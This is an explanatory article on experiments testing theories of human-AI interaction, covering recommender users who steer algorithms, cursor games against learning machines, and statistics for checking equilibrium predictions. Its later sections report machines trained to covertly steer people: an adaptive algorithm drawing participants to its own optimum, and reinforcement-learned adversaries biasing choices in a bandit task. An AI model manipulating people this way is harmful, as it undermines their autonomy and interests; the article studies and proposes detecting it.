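# Experiments with human participants as tests of theories of human-AI interaction

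## What an experiment on people can test in a theory of human-AI interaction

Human-AI interaction is the study of what happens when people use, instruct, compete with or take advice from AI systems. Theories in this area describe how people and AI systems affect each other. For example, a listener's clicks change the songs that a music service offers, and those songs change the listener's next clicks. Engineers and economists borrow much of the mathematics for these theories from game theory and decision theory, along with the assumptions that people respond in the best way available to them, hold correct beliefs, and give feedback that shows what they want. A controlled experiment can check such assumptions by having human participants interact with a machine, varying one feature of the situation, and recording what they do.

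### The four parts of a theory

A theory of interaction has to specify who acts, what each party wants, what each party knows, and what rule each party uses to choose. (For a machine, "wants" is shorthand for the quantity its program is written to increase or decrease, and "knows" for the data it receives.) A prediction requires all four. For example, knowing that a listener loves punk isn't enough to predict whether she will press "like" on a punk song, because that also depends on what she thinks the button does and whether she cares which songs come next.

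Recommenders are a good everyday example of a learning machine, a program that changes its behaviour in response to what a person does. They pick songs, videos or products for a user based on past behaviour. The usual working theory of the user is roughly that each account belongs to one person, who wants to enjoy each item, gives no thought to the algorithm, and presses "like" on whatever pleases them. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, ran an experiment on music listeners and then asked them how they behave on the platforms they use. The replies included counterexamples to every part of this theory.

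On the question of who acts, one respondent worried about friends with other tastes searching for music on the respondent's phone, and another kept many YouTube accounts so that links from a friend would not affect the recommendations. As for what users want, several disliked being "pigeonholed" and pressed buttons to keep the selection varied. A theory that scores each song separately cannot represent a taste for variety, which concerns the whole sequence of songs, and Cen and colleagues concede that their own model has this limitation. On what users know, one respondent clicked away quickly from dull items for fear that the algorithm would treat lingering as a sign of interest, a belief that could be right or wrong. The rule of choice fails most plainly for a participant who hated a Blink-182 song in the study but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping for more punk.

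Anecdotes like these establish that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is. In the survey, about 47 percent of respondents described clear attempts to steer their algorithms. That figure is uncertain because ChatGPT classified the responses, in ten separate sessions, with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points.

The rule of choice is the part that Cen and colleagues put into mathematics. Write $Z_t$ for the song at step $t$, $B_t$ for what the user does with it, and $U(Z_t,B_t)$ for the payoff, a number that the user tries to make large. A naive user picks whatever pays best right now:

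$$\pi^{\text{naive}}(Z_t)=\arg\max_{B}\,U(Z_t,B).$$

The symbol $\pi$ stands for a policy, a rule that turns the other party's action (here, a song) into one's own. A strategic user picks the policy that maximises the expected total over all $T$ songs,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}U(Z_t,B_t)\right],$$

where later songs depend on earlier behaviour through the algorithm that the user *believes* to be at work. The naive rule contains neither that belief nor the horizon $T$. So if two groups of otherwise similar people hold different beliefs about the algorithm and behave differently, the naive rule is wrong for at least some of them. Nobody has to know what music they truly like.

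### Games and decisions

Some theories treat the machine as a second player, and others treat it as a source of information. Decision models are of the second kind: a person receives a machine's prediction or advice and then chooses, and only the person's choice is studied. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2025) gives the example of someone deciding whether to book a flight after seeing a model's prediction of delay. The paper's formal definition of a decision problem matters for judging such studies. An experiment can test the assumption that people make good use of the information they see.

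A game-theoretic model applies when the machine adapts to the person or has a goal of its own. Each one's best action then depends on what the other will do. Theorists usually express the goals as cost functions, which give each player a number to minimize (a payoff with its sign reversed) that depends on both players' actions. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, showed participants their cost as the height of a bar on a screen and told them to make the bar as small as possible. The experimenters set this prescribed goal so that they could test how people choose actions to reach it. The test therefore also relies on an assumption outside the theory, called an auxiliary assumption, that participants actually adopted the goal.

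A small game from Conitzer (2016), *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, shows what an experiment can test. The paper gives payoffs, and subtracting each from 3 turns them into costs without changing the strategic situation. The person chooses the row and the machine chooses the column. Each cell lists the person's cost first.

| | Machine plays Left | Machine plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Person plays Up | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
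| Person plays Down | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |

A best response is the action that gives a player the lowest cost, given what the other player does. The person's best response is always Up, which has a cost of 2 instead of 3 against Left and 0 instead of 1 against Right. The machine's best response is Left against Up and Right against Down. If both choose at the same time, they end at Up and Left, with a cost of 2 each. This pair of actions is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing only their own action.

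Now the person moves first and cannot take the move back, and the machine responds after seeing it. The machine still answers Up with Left, which gives the person a cost of 2. It answers Down with Right, which gives the person a cost of 1, so the person should play Down. Economists call this outcome a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player, the leader, chooses knowing that the other will best-respond. Merely announcing Down would not be enough, as Conitzer points out, because the person would always gain by switching back to Up, and a machine that foresees this would stay with Left.

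The two cases have the same players and costs but differ in the order of moves and in what the person takes into account. A person who treats the machine's current action as fixed plays Up, while one who has worked out that the machine follows plays Down. Game theory provides both predictions but does not predict whether a real person, facing a machine that responds quickly, will work out that it follows. Chasnov and colleagues complain that earlier work on adaptive machines mostly assumed answers to such questions instead of testing them.

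### How a controlled experiment works

The music study illustrates the standard vocabulary. Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people and analysed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme readings. Everyone used a purpose-built music player for two five-minute sessions. At the start, half read that they would get personalised recommendations at the end, which lengthens the horizon $T$. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, each participant read one of three messages about how the algorithm learns. Some read nothing specific, some read that it would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and some read that it would pay more attention to listening time.

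These messages are the treatments, the conditions that the experimenter assigns and varies. Participants were assigned messages at random, so the groups differed beforehand only by chance. The songs were also random, regardless of what participants pressed. If the player had really adapted, participants who behaved differently would soon have heard different music, and nobody could have separated the effect of the message from the effect of the songs.

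An experiment that compares different people under different conditions, as here, has a between-subject design. In a within-subject design, each person goes through all the conditions. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, notes that the within-subject design can detect smaller effects but needs three further assumptions: every participant stays to the end, outcomes do not drift with time, and an earlier condition does not affect outcomes in a later one. The last assumption is a problem for studies of people learning about a machine, because they may carry what they learn in one condition into the next.

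A study has internal validity to the degree that it shows that its treatment caused the observed difference. In List's formulation, a study is internally valid when the difference between its groups equals the average causal effect. External validity is the degree to which the result holds for other people, settings, treatments and outcomes, a definition that *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) takes from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell.

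In the music study, participants who had read about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who had read about listening time. Expecting recommendations added 3.6 ratings. Both results count against the naive rule. A wish to oblige the experimenter could explain why people who read that likes matter would press "like", but it poorly explains why participants who had read about listening time pressed the buttons less than those who had read nothing specific, since neither message mentioned the buttons.

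The experiment provides weaker evidence for the strategic rule than against the naive one. If people tailor their behaviour to get better recommendations, the message about the algorithm should have the most effect on those who expect recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of this, which they call surprising. The reason may be habit, since people used to steering Spotify's algorithm may keep doing so even when they have nothing to gain. The researchers did not fit their model to the data, so the experiment does not show how closely participants maximised anything.

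### Three aims, and why one set of data may not serve them all

Researchers may run a study to test a theory's prediction, to measure an effect, or to forecast deployment, meaning the use of an AI system in ordinary life or work. Roth (1986) made a similar division in *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics*. He sorted experiments into those that speak to theorists, search for facts, or whisper "into the Ears of Princes", and thought most did more than one of these.

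An experiment can test a prediction even if its setup is very artificial. Roth describes bargaining experiments in which two players divide lottery tickets, and each ticket raises its holder's chance of winning that player's own prize. One player's prize is 20 dollars and the other's is 5. If they don't agree, both get nothing. A family of bargaining theories predicts an even split of the tickets, regardless of the prizes and who knows about them. When the player with the small prize knew both prizes, agreements clustered around two points. One was the even split, and the other gave 20 percent of the tickets to the player with the large prize and 80 percent to the other, so that each could expect 4 dollars on average. The tickets cancel out differences in appetite for risk, which would otherwise blur the prediction. People rarely bargain over lottery tickets outside a laboratory, but the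 theories apply to this case as much as to any other, so a failure here shows that something in them is wrong.

To measure an effect, an experiment must estimate the size of the difference as well as show that one exists. Random assignment lets Cen and colleagues say that their messages raised the average from 6.4 ratings to 11.7 among these participants, with this player, over five minutes. This average does not show how many people changed their behaviour. A few could have changed a great deal, or many a little, and some could have changed in the opposite direction.

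The same data are even less useful for forecasting. Suppose a music service wants to know how its users' ratings will shift if it changes its algorithm. Real users seldom read a description of the algorithm; they form their beliefs through months of use, and the songs they hear depend on what they press. The experiment used a sentence of text to set participants' beliefs, and their behaviour had no effect on the songs they heard. Those two choices made the comparison clean, but they also removed much of what the forecast would need to account for. Cen and colleagues acknowledge the problem with beliefs, and add that music may be a poor guide to news or job platforms, where more is at stake. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that a single trial is informative about one configuration of people, task, setting and AI system,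 which researchers should specify.

A trial can also be a decent basis for forecasting what people will do but a bad test of any theory about why they do it. Suppose a platform tries a new algorithm on a random half of its users, and clicks go up. The trial gives a trustworthy measurement of the increase in the place where the platform means to use the algorithm, so it helps forecast next month's clicks. But the increase doesn't show why people are clicking more. They may prefer the new selection, or they may like it less and be clicking in the hope of changing what the algorithm shows them.

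Experimental economists faced the conflict between control and realism long before machine learning, when they used computer programs as participants' opponents or partners. *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (March, 2019) reviewed 90 such studies, from a practice then more than five decades old. Economists first used these computer players for control. In 1967 Messick called experiments in which people play each other simultaneously a "noncontrol method", since the experimenter controls neither side. In 1978 Roth and Murnighan used programmed opponents so that differences between participants would not merely reflect differences between the people they played. In terms of the four parts, a programmed opponent fixes one player's rule of choice so that the experiment can test the human player's rule. Economists only later began to study the encounter itself, asking how people's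 behavior changes because the other player is a machine, and which of the two does better.

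## Equilibrium as a prediction: people playing against learning algorithms

A programmed opponent can learn during the game instead of following a fixed script, and game theory then predicts where the person and the program will end up. Chasnov and colleagues designed a game to test such predictions in play against three learning algorithms. They collected the data in 2020, posted a preprint in 2023 with the derivations and the result of each statistical test, and published the paper in *Scientific Reports* in August 2025.

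### Predictions from two cost functions

The person controls one number, $h$, by moving a cursor from side to side. The left edge of the browser window is $-1$ and the right edge is $+1$. The machine controls another number, $m$, which the person cannot see. Their cost functions are

$$c_H(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac{7}{30}m^2-\tfrac13hm+\tfrac{2}{15}h-\tfrac{22}{75}m+\tfrac{12}{125},$$

$$c_M(h,m)=\tfrac12m^2+h^2-hm.$$

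The coefficients look arbitrary because Chasnov and colleagues first chose well-separated equilibria, then solved for the coefficients that would produce them. The person's cost falls to zero at $h=0.1$, $m=0.7$, and the machine's at $h=0$, $m=0$, so their goals partly conflict.

To find the best responses, set the derivative of each player's cost with respect to their own action to zero:

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h}=h-\tfrac13m+\tfrac{2}{15}=0\;\Rightarrow\;h=\tfrac{m}{3}-\tfrac{2}{15},\qquad \frac{\partial c_M}{\partial m}=m-h=0\;\Rightarrow\;m=h.$$

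The machine's best response is simply to copy the person. At a Nash equilibrium both equations hold at once, so $h=h/3-2/15$, which gives $h=m=-0.2$.

The person can do better by taking the copying into account. Substituting $m=h$ into the person's cost *before* minimising gives

$$c_H(h,h)=\tfrac25h^2-\tfrac{4}{25}h+\tfrac{12}{125},$$

and this curve is lowest at $h=0.2$. The machine copies, so $m=0.2$ as well. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader. It lies on the other side of the window's centre from the Nash equilibrium, which makes the two predictions easy to tell apart.

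A machine that commits to a rule has a further option. Suppose it plays $m=Lh$, where the slope $L$ is how far the machine moves for each unit that the cursor moves. The person's best response to this rule is

$$h=\frac{22L-10}{35L^2-50L+75}.$$

With a slope of 1, the machine copies the person's action, and the formula gives 0.2 as before. A slope of $5/11$ makes the numerator zero, so the person's best action is $h=0$. The machine's action is then also 0, where its own cost is lowest.

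Suppose both actions start at 0. If the machine stood still, moving the cursor slightly to the right would raise the person's cost at a rate of $2/15$ per unit. But the machine also moves to the right, and each unit of its movement lowers the person's cost by $22/75$. With a slope of $5/11$, the two effects cancel. Any move away from 0 then raises the person's cost, so the person stays there. Game theorists call this outcome a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the leader commits to a way of responding instead of a single action.

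Putting these actions into the cost functions gives the following costs.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leads | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Machine's optimum, reached with slope 5/11 | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

The person does worse at the machine's optimum than when leading a machine that copies, but better than at the Nash equilibrium. Whether the steering harms the person therefore depends on which of these alternatives is the baseline.

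### What participants did

Chasnov and colleagues recruited participants from all countries on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each of the three experiments had 20 participants, and nobody took part in more than one. Participants had to keep a rectangle small. Its height was the square root of their cost, which makes small differences at low cost easier to see. A session took 10 to 14 minutes and paid 2 dollars, however small the rectangle was.

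Participants began each trial by moving the cursor to a random position. The software also flipped left and right at random between trials, so a good position on one trial might be on the opposite side on the next. This made it harder to do well by remembering a spot on the screen.

In the first experiment, the machine changed its action by gradient descent, a standard method in machine learning that takes repeated small steps in the direction that lowers a cost. Sixty times a second it updated its action to

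$$m^{+}=m-\alpha(m-h)=(1-\alpha)m+\alpha h.$$

The adaptation rate $\alpha$ sets how quickly the machine moves towards the person's current action. Participants played two 40-second trials at each of seven rates from 0 to 1, in random order. At a rate of 0.003, the machine takes nearly four seconds to close half the distance to a cursor that stays still. At 0.1 it takes about a tenth of a second, and at 1 it copies the cursor at the next update. At 0, the experimenters fixed the machine's action at $-0.2$.

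As the rate rose, participants' actions shifted from the Nash equilibrium to the Stackelberg equilibrium. At rate 0, the average of their median positions was far from 0.2 and did not differ significantly from $-0.2$ ($P=0.20$). At rate 1, it was far from $-0.2$ and did not differ significantly from 0.2 ($P=0.49$). (The $P$ value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true average were exactly the predicted one. A high value does not prove that the two agree.) The task was harder than it may sound, because at rate 0 a participant who left the cursor in the centre of the window saw a rectangle only about 7 percent taller than the best one available.

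Participants reached the leader's outcome against a fast machine, but they need not have worked out that the machine was following them. A person who always moves the cursor in the direction that would lower the cost if the machine stayed still can settle only at the Nash equilibrium, where both best-response equations hold. This is true at any positive rate of machine adaptation, so Chasnov and colleagues point out that the shift they observed rules out this kind of player.

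Their simulations suggest a simple alternative, in which the person moves the cursor a little, waits to see what happens to the cost, and keeps going if it has fallen. With a slow machine, the change in cost mostly reflects the person's own move. With a fast machine, it also includes the machine's reaction, so trial and error leads to the Stackelberg equilibrium. The simulation reproduced the shift between the two equilibria. The term "leader" therefore describes where participants ended up and shouldn't be read as an account of how they reasoned.

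One participant commented afterwards that anyone could abuse the task by keeping the cursor still. The participant may have been noticing the effect of a slow machine. If the cursor stays at 0.2 and the machine starts to its left, the rectangle shrinks as the machine catches up, even though the participant does nothing.

### Which side of the equilibrium is under test

At the two extreme rates, the experiment tested only the person's half of the equilibrium prediction, because the setup guaranteed the machine's half. At rate 0, the experimenters fixed the machine at $-0.2$, so the participant faced a fixed curve with its lowest point at $-0.2$. At rate 1, the machine was programmed to play $m=h$, so the participant faced a different fixed curve, with its lowest point at 0.2.

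These conditions therefore test whether people can find the lowest point of a one-dimensional curve by moving a cursor and watching a rectangle. The theory assumes that they can, and they might have failed. But an experiment could test this assumption just as well by giving participants the two curves without a second player.

Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009), in *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, turned two classic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, into movement tasks in which players competed for control while trying to save effort. Pairs of people mostly reached Nash equilibria, but individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative solutions.

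The second and third experiments by Chasnov and colleagues test the theory more strictly than the extreme rates in the first, and their results are less clear-cut. In these experiments, the machine's rule depended on how the participant had responded in earlier trials. A participant who responded poorly would have sent the machine in the wrong direction, and the pair would have missed the predicted outcome.

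### Machines that learn from the person's responses

In the second experiment, the machine estimated the participant's policy and then chose its best rule given that estimate. Game theorists call such an estimate a conjecture. Trials lasted 20 seconds and came in pairs. The machine played $m=Lh$ in the first trial of each pair and added a constant to that rule in the second. To estimate the policy, it then divided the change in the participant's median action by the change in its own.

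For example, suppose that the machine is copying ($L=1$) and adds 0.06. A participant who keeps the rectangle as small as possible moves the cursor 0.01 to the left, which leaves the machine's action only 0.05 higher than before. The ratio is $-0.01/0.05=-0.2$. If the machine takes this ratio $\tilde L_H$ as a fixed fact about the person, the slope that minimises its cost is

$$L^{+}=\frac{1-2\tilde L_H}{1-\tilde L_H}=\frac{1.4}{1.2}\approx1.17.$$

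The participant then faces a new rule and responds differently, so the machine has to estimate again. The machine went through this cycle ten times. In theory, the slope rises from 1 towards about 1.35, where the machine's conjecture about the person and the person's conjecture about the machine are both correct. This point is called a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, and in this game it lies at about $h=0.276$ and $m=0.373$.

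This modelling leaves the machine worse off. At the predicted endpoint, its cost is about 0.043, up from 0.020 when it only copied, while the person's cost falls from 0.080 to 0.060. Each update is optimal if the person's policy stays the same, but the person changes it in response.

Participants' policies matched the theory well. At every iteration, the machine's estimate of their policy was statistically indistinguishable from the predicted one, and the final slopes were also close to the predicted slopes. Their actions fitted less well, and the paper gives two accounts of them that are hard to reconcile. Chasnov and colleagues write in the main text that the shift away from the Stackelberg equilibrium was significant for policies but not for actions. In the supplement's table of tests, however, the final actions differ significantly from *both* the Stackelberg equilibrium and the predicted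 endpoint ($P=0.02$ for the latter), as if participants had moved in the right direction and stopped short. On either account the actions did not reach the predicted endpoint, so the paper's summary that "actions or policies" converged in all three experiments holds here only for policies.

In the third experiment, the machine adjusted its slope without modeling the participant. It tried two slightly different slopes in a pair of trials, then moved its slope in the direction of the one that gave it the lower cost. This is gradient descent again, but applied to the machine's rule instead of its action. The machine started by copying the participant, with a slope of 1. In theory, its slope should approach $5/11$, or about 0.45, and so draw the participant to 0.

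By the last iteration, participants' actions had moved well away from 0.2 and did not differ significantly from 0 ($P=0.07$). The machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum either. The final slope, however, differed significantly from both 1 and $5/11$. Part of the gap from $5/11$ may be due to the algorithm stopping early. Even with perfect responses from the person and exact measurements of the gradient, nine updates under the published rule would lower the slope from 1 to only about 0.47, slightly above the target of $5/11$ (about 0.45).

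Chasnov and colleagues also state that all their tests have 19 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of participants, but the printed values for the third experiment fit 9 degrees of freedom, as if the tests had used ten observations. The discrepancy matters because the supplement gives a $t$ value of 2.1 for participants' final actions, which with 19 degrees of freedom would be almost exactly at the 0.05 threshold for a significant difference from the machine's optimum.

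The supplement has several variations with new participants. In one, the third algorithm started from a slope of 0, so the machine at first ignored the cursor. This led to the same outcome, with the middle half of participants' actions including the machine's optimum from the fourth update onward. In another, the researchers moved the machine's optimum to nine different points, and 18 participants followed it. They also repeated all three experiments with a differently shaped cost function for the person, using 20 participants each, and again reported shifts towards the predicted outcomes. These variations make it unlikely that the main results depend on a lucky choice of coefficients.

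The third experiment is the most striking because participants' good performance let the machine steer them. Chasnov and colleagues say the machine could "outsmart" people who were choosing optimal actions. Anyone who responded carelessly to the rectangle would have been harder to steer.

A participant could in principle have accepted a taller rectangle for a while to teach the machine a better rule. Some of the music listeners in Cen and colleagues' study did something like this when they rated songs to influence later ones. Chasnov and colleagues did not see this kind of higher-level play, and suggest that limited computing resources in people and machines may explain its absence. But their design gave participants little reason to try it. The machine's actions were hidden, nobody explained how it learned, and participants earned no extra money for a smaller rectangle. So the experiment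 is weak evidence about what people would do if they knew that an algorithm was steering them and had something to lose.

### What the person can see

The outcome depends on what the person sees on the screen as well as on the cost functions and the machine's algorithm. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) varied the display. The team included all three researchers behind the original game.

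They tested versions in which the person, the machine or both controlled two numbers instead of one, with 30 participants per version. In the version where both controlled two, the person moved the cursor horizontally and vertically. The Nash equilibrium was at $(-0.25,-0.25)$ for the person and the Stackelberg equilibrium at $(0.25,0.25)$. The machine used gradient descent at one of five rates from 0 to 1, in 25-second trials.

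One group saw a circle whose radius showed their current cost, much like the original rectangle. As the rate rose, their actions shifted from near the Nash equilibrium to near the Stackelberg equilibrium, and at the middle rate of 0.01 the median action was close to the midpoint between the two. A second group saw a map of nearby costs, drawn as a grid of 49 dots around the cursor, with lighter dots marking lower costs.

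Each dot on the map showed what the person's cost would be at that position if the machine kept its current action, so the map was accurate only if the machine did not change its action. A participant who always heads for the lightest dot is therefore best-responding to the machine's current action, and this leads to the Nash equilibrium. Against a fast machine, the dot has darkened by the time the participant reaches it, because the machine's action has changed too.

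With the map, the median actions still shifted towards the Stackelberg equilibrium at higher rates, but they were generally closer to the Nash equilibrium than with the circle. At the middle rate, participants' cost rose. The extra information seems to have led some of them to a worse outcome, since the Nash equilibrium is worse for the person than the Stackelberg equilibrium. Isa and colleagues suggest that participants relied on the map when they couldn't anticipate the machine, and on the colour under the cursor when the machine reacted so quickly that the map was misleading. They propose using eye tracking to check this, because the cursor data don't show where people were looking.

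A difference in sampling speed may also explain at least part of the effect. The software recorded 60 samples per second with the circle but only 24 with the map. If the machine updated once per sample, as in the published algorithm, it adapted more slowly in the map condition at the same nominal rate. At a rate of 0.001, for example, a machine that updates 60 times a second closes about 78 percent of the distance to its best response over a 25-second trial if the person stays still. At 24 updates a second, it closes about 45 percent. A slower machine pushes outcomes towards the Nash equilibrium, which is the effect that Isa and colleagues attribute to the display. Running both displays at the same speed would show whether this explanation is right.

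Even if this doubt is justified, a person who trusts the map and one who watches only their current cost could in theory reach different equilibria with the same cost function and the same machine. To predict which equilibrium a person will reach, a theory needs an account of what people see and which part of it they use.

### Using the same method to help the person

A machine that can draw people towards its own optimum might also be able to find what is optimal for them. This would be useful for a device such as an exoskeleton, a powered frame that supports a person's movements. The designer wants to reduce the wearer's effort, but the machine often can't measure it directly. A common approach is to infer the person's cost function from their behaviour and then minimise it, but the inference can be difficult, and several cost functions may fit the same behaviour.

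Isa, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *A Learning Algorithm That Attains the Human Optimum*, skipped that step. The person and the machine in their game share the cost

$$c(h,m)=\tfrac12h^2+\tfrac12m^2,$$

which is lowest when both actions are 0. Participants saw the cost as the radius of a circle. The machine had no access to the cost and observed only the actions.

In the simplest version, the machine starts with an estimate $(\hat h,\hat m)$ of where the cost is lowest and tests it in two trials. In one trial, the machine keeps its action fixed at $\hat m$, and the action the person settles on becomes the new estimate of $h$. In the other, the machine plays $m=(h-\hat h)+\hat m$, so its action moves with the person's, which gives the person some control over it. The machine's final action in that trial becomes the new estimate of $m$.

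Suppose the machine's guess is correct for the person's action, at 0, but is 0.4 for its own. In the second trial, a person who minimises the circle will move the cursor to $-0.2$. This raises their own part of the cost, but it also moves the machine from 0.4 to 0.2, which lowers the cost by more. The machine then adopts 0.2 as its guess, and in the next trial the person moves it to 0.1. The error halves with every round, and the machine's updates don't require the size of the circle.

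Eighty participants played this version for ten rounds, with ten people assigned to each of eight starting guesses arranged in a circle around the optimum. Another 60 played three other versions, 20 in each, in which one or both players controlled two numbers. In every version, the machine's guesses moved quickly towards the optimum, much as the researchers had predicted by simulating a person who responded perfectly.

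Two features of the design made success more likely. First, the cost function has no term that combines $h$ and $m$, so when the machine holds still, the person's best position is always 0, wherever the machine is. (Isa and colleagues mention pilot experiments that also worked with the more complicated cost functions of the earlier studies, but give no data.) Second, participants had to pass attention checks at the start, middle and end by finding the position that minimised the circle to within an eighth of the screen, and those who failed five times were excluded. The algorithm depends on people finding their best response, and the checks removed anyone who couldn't. This screening is reasonable if the aim is to show that the algorithm works with people who can do this, but it makes the study a poor test of how common such people are.

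Isa and colleagues name the prescribed cost as the key limitation. They could verify that the machine had found the optimum only because they had set it, and a wearer's real goal might behave differently from a circle on a screen. They propose studying walking with an exoskeleton next, since researchers can measure people's energy use by analysing their breath.

### Steering people without an equilibrium

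The predictions for all of these games rest on the assumption that people best-respond to a known cost. A machine with enough data on how people choose can also steer them without such a theory. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained machines to do this in three simple tasks.

The first was a two-armed bandit, a standard task in which people choose repeatedly between two options and learn from the rewards. Participants picked the left or right square on a screen, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the machine determined whether each square would give a reward. The goal was for people to choose one square, the target, as often as possible. The machine had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task, so it could not make the target more rewarding overall.

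Training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too many trials, so Dezfouli and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict human choices, using existing data from 484 people who had done the task without an adversary. They then trained the adversary against this network by reinforcement learning, which improves a program's behaviour by trial and error. They tested it on 157 new participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

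These participants chose the target on 70 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent one might expect when rewards are equal in number. The network used to simulate participants chose it on 76.4 percent, so the adversary was somewhat less effective on real people than on the model. The researchers suggest that a difference between the two groups of participants may explain the gap.

Simulations indicate that the adversary tended to place the target's rewards on trials where the person was likely to choose the target, and the other square's rewards on trials where the person was unlikely to choose it. People saw only the outcome of the square they picked, so they missed most of the other square's rewards, and the target looked better than it was.

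Favouring the target may have been a sensible response to the outcomes participants saw, rather than a mistake. Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each option from experience, and Q-learning chose the target on 73.4 percent of trials. The weakness therefore seems to apply to learning from incomplete feedback in general, at least when someone else controls the feedback.

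The other two tasks involved withholding a response and exchanging money with a partner, and the researchers report that the adversaries succeeded in both. They also trained a version for the money game whose goal was a fair outcome, to show that the method can serve other ends. In a 2021 news release from CSIRO, the Australian science agency where he worked, Dezfouli called the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The increase from 50 to 70 percent is large given how tightly the machine was constrained, but participants were choosing between two squares and had no reason to prefer either one except the rewards the machine controlled.

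Later work has tried to explain what such adversaries do. *Attractor Inversion* replaces the large predictive network with one that has only four internal units, small enough to plot how its state changes over time. Its analysis of the bandit task and the response-withholding task suggests that the adversary changes the preference a person drifts towards when no reward arrives, rather than nudging each choice separately. The paper proposes using this to detect covert steering. *Adversarial Testing in LLMs* (2025) puts language models in the human participant's place, in a bandit task and a repeated trust game.

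## Agreement with a prediction: what the statistics must show

In the cursor game, Chasnov and colleagues compared participants' average position with a predicted point and mostly took a P value above 0.05 as agreement. Researchers usually run such tests to show that two things differ. Differences are harder to detect in a small or noisy study, so counting a failure to detect one as agreement makes agreement easier to find in a worse study.

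### Predicting a difference and predicting a point

*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* reports a typical test. Participants learned a task from earlier players, and in some populations the first learners could learn from machine players. Over four generations, the odds that a person's move matched the machine's were about 2.4 times as high in these populations as in all-human ones (95 percent interval 1.8 to 3.1). A theory that predicts only that some of the machine's influence persists would also have fit a ratio of 1.3 or 10. If there is any real effect, adding participants makes such a theory easier to confirm.

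When a theory predicts an exact value, adding participants makes the test harder to pass. No real population has an average of exactly 0.2, so a large enough study will almost certainly reject that prediction. A study with few participants will reject almost none of the predictions close to the true average. A textbook chapter, *How big a sample do I need?*, describes a researcher who compares children's vocabulary in two groups of ten families and gets a P value of 0.23, although earlier evidence indicates a real effect. Most likely, the effect is small and ten families per group are too few to show it. It would be a mistake to conclude that the groups have equal vocabularies, and researchers can make the same mistake when they compare participants' behaviour with an equilibrium.

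### A worked example

The numbers here are invented. Suppose that a theory predicts an average action of 0.2, and that 20 people play the game once each, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between them. The standard error, which measures how far the sample average typically strays from the true one, is

$$\frac{0.2}{\sqrt{20}}\approx0.045.$$

For 20 people, the 95 percent interval extends 2.09 standard errors to each side, or about 0.094. If the observed average is 0.15, the interval runs from 0.056 to 0.244. The difference from the predicted 0.2 is not significant (P is about 0.28). But a prediction of 0.1 would give exactly the same P value, since 0.15 is halfway between 0.1 and 0.2.

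Power is the probability that a test detects a real deviation. If the true average is 0.1, this study's power is about 56 percent, so someone who reads a non-significant result as agreement would accept the wrong prediction about 44 percent of the time.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the theory. The researchers first fix a margin, the largest deviation that they would still call agreement. The test then starts from the assumption that the true deviation is at least that large, and the theory passes only if the data refute this in both directions. With a margin of 0.1, the observed average $\bar h$ has to satisfy

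$$|\bar h-0.2|<0.1-1.73\times0.0447\approx0.023,$$

where 1.73 is the one-sided 5 percent cut-off for 20 people. An average of 0.15 fails. Even if the theory is exactly right, a study of this size passes only about 40 percent of the time, and raising that to 80 percent takes about 36 people.

If a rival theory predicts −0.2, the observed average of 0.15 is nearly eight standard errors from its prediction, so the data rule it out. If the true average is 0.2, a study with only five people would have about a 90 percent chance of rejecting the rival. Telling apart two theories whose predictions are far apart can therefore take far fewer people than confirming one of them. However, rejecting −0.2 does not count against a theory that predicts 0.1.

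How large the margin should be depends on what the researcher wants to know. In the cursor game, with a machine that copies the person, missing the best position by 0.1 makes the rectangle only about 2.5 percent taller, so a researcher who wants to know whether people keep the rectangle about as small as they can might accept a margin of 0.1. A researcher who wants to know how precisely a machine can position people would need a smaller one. Either way, the researcher has to choose the margin before seeing the data, since anyone who has seen the data can widen the margin until the theory passes.

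### The published tests in the cursor game

The supplement to the cursor game reports enough to calculate the intervals. A $t$ value is the number of standard errors between the observed average and a prediction, and the supplement gives one for each of two predictions, using the same observations. With the copying machine, the predictions are the Nash equilibrium at −0.2 ($t = 21.2$) and the Stackelberg equilibrium at 0.2 ($t = -0.7$). The two predictions are 21.9 standard errors apart, so one standard error is $0.4/21.9\approx0.018$, and the observed average is about 0.187. The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table.

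| Participants' actions | Prediction | Average | 95% interval | P against the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, fixed machine | −0.2 | −0.182 | −0.21 to −0.15 | 0.20 |
| Experiment 1, copying machine | 0.2 | 0.187 | 0.15 to 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Experiment 2, last round | 0.276 | 0.250 | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.02 |
| Experiment 3, last round | 0 | 0.044 | −0.003 to 0.09 | 0.07 |

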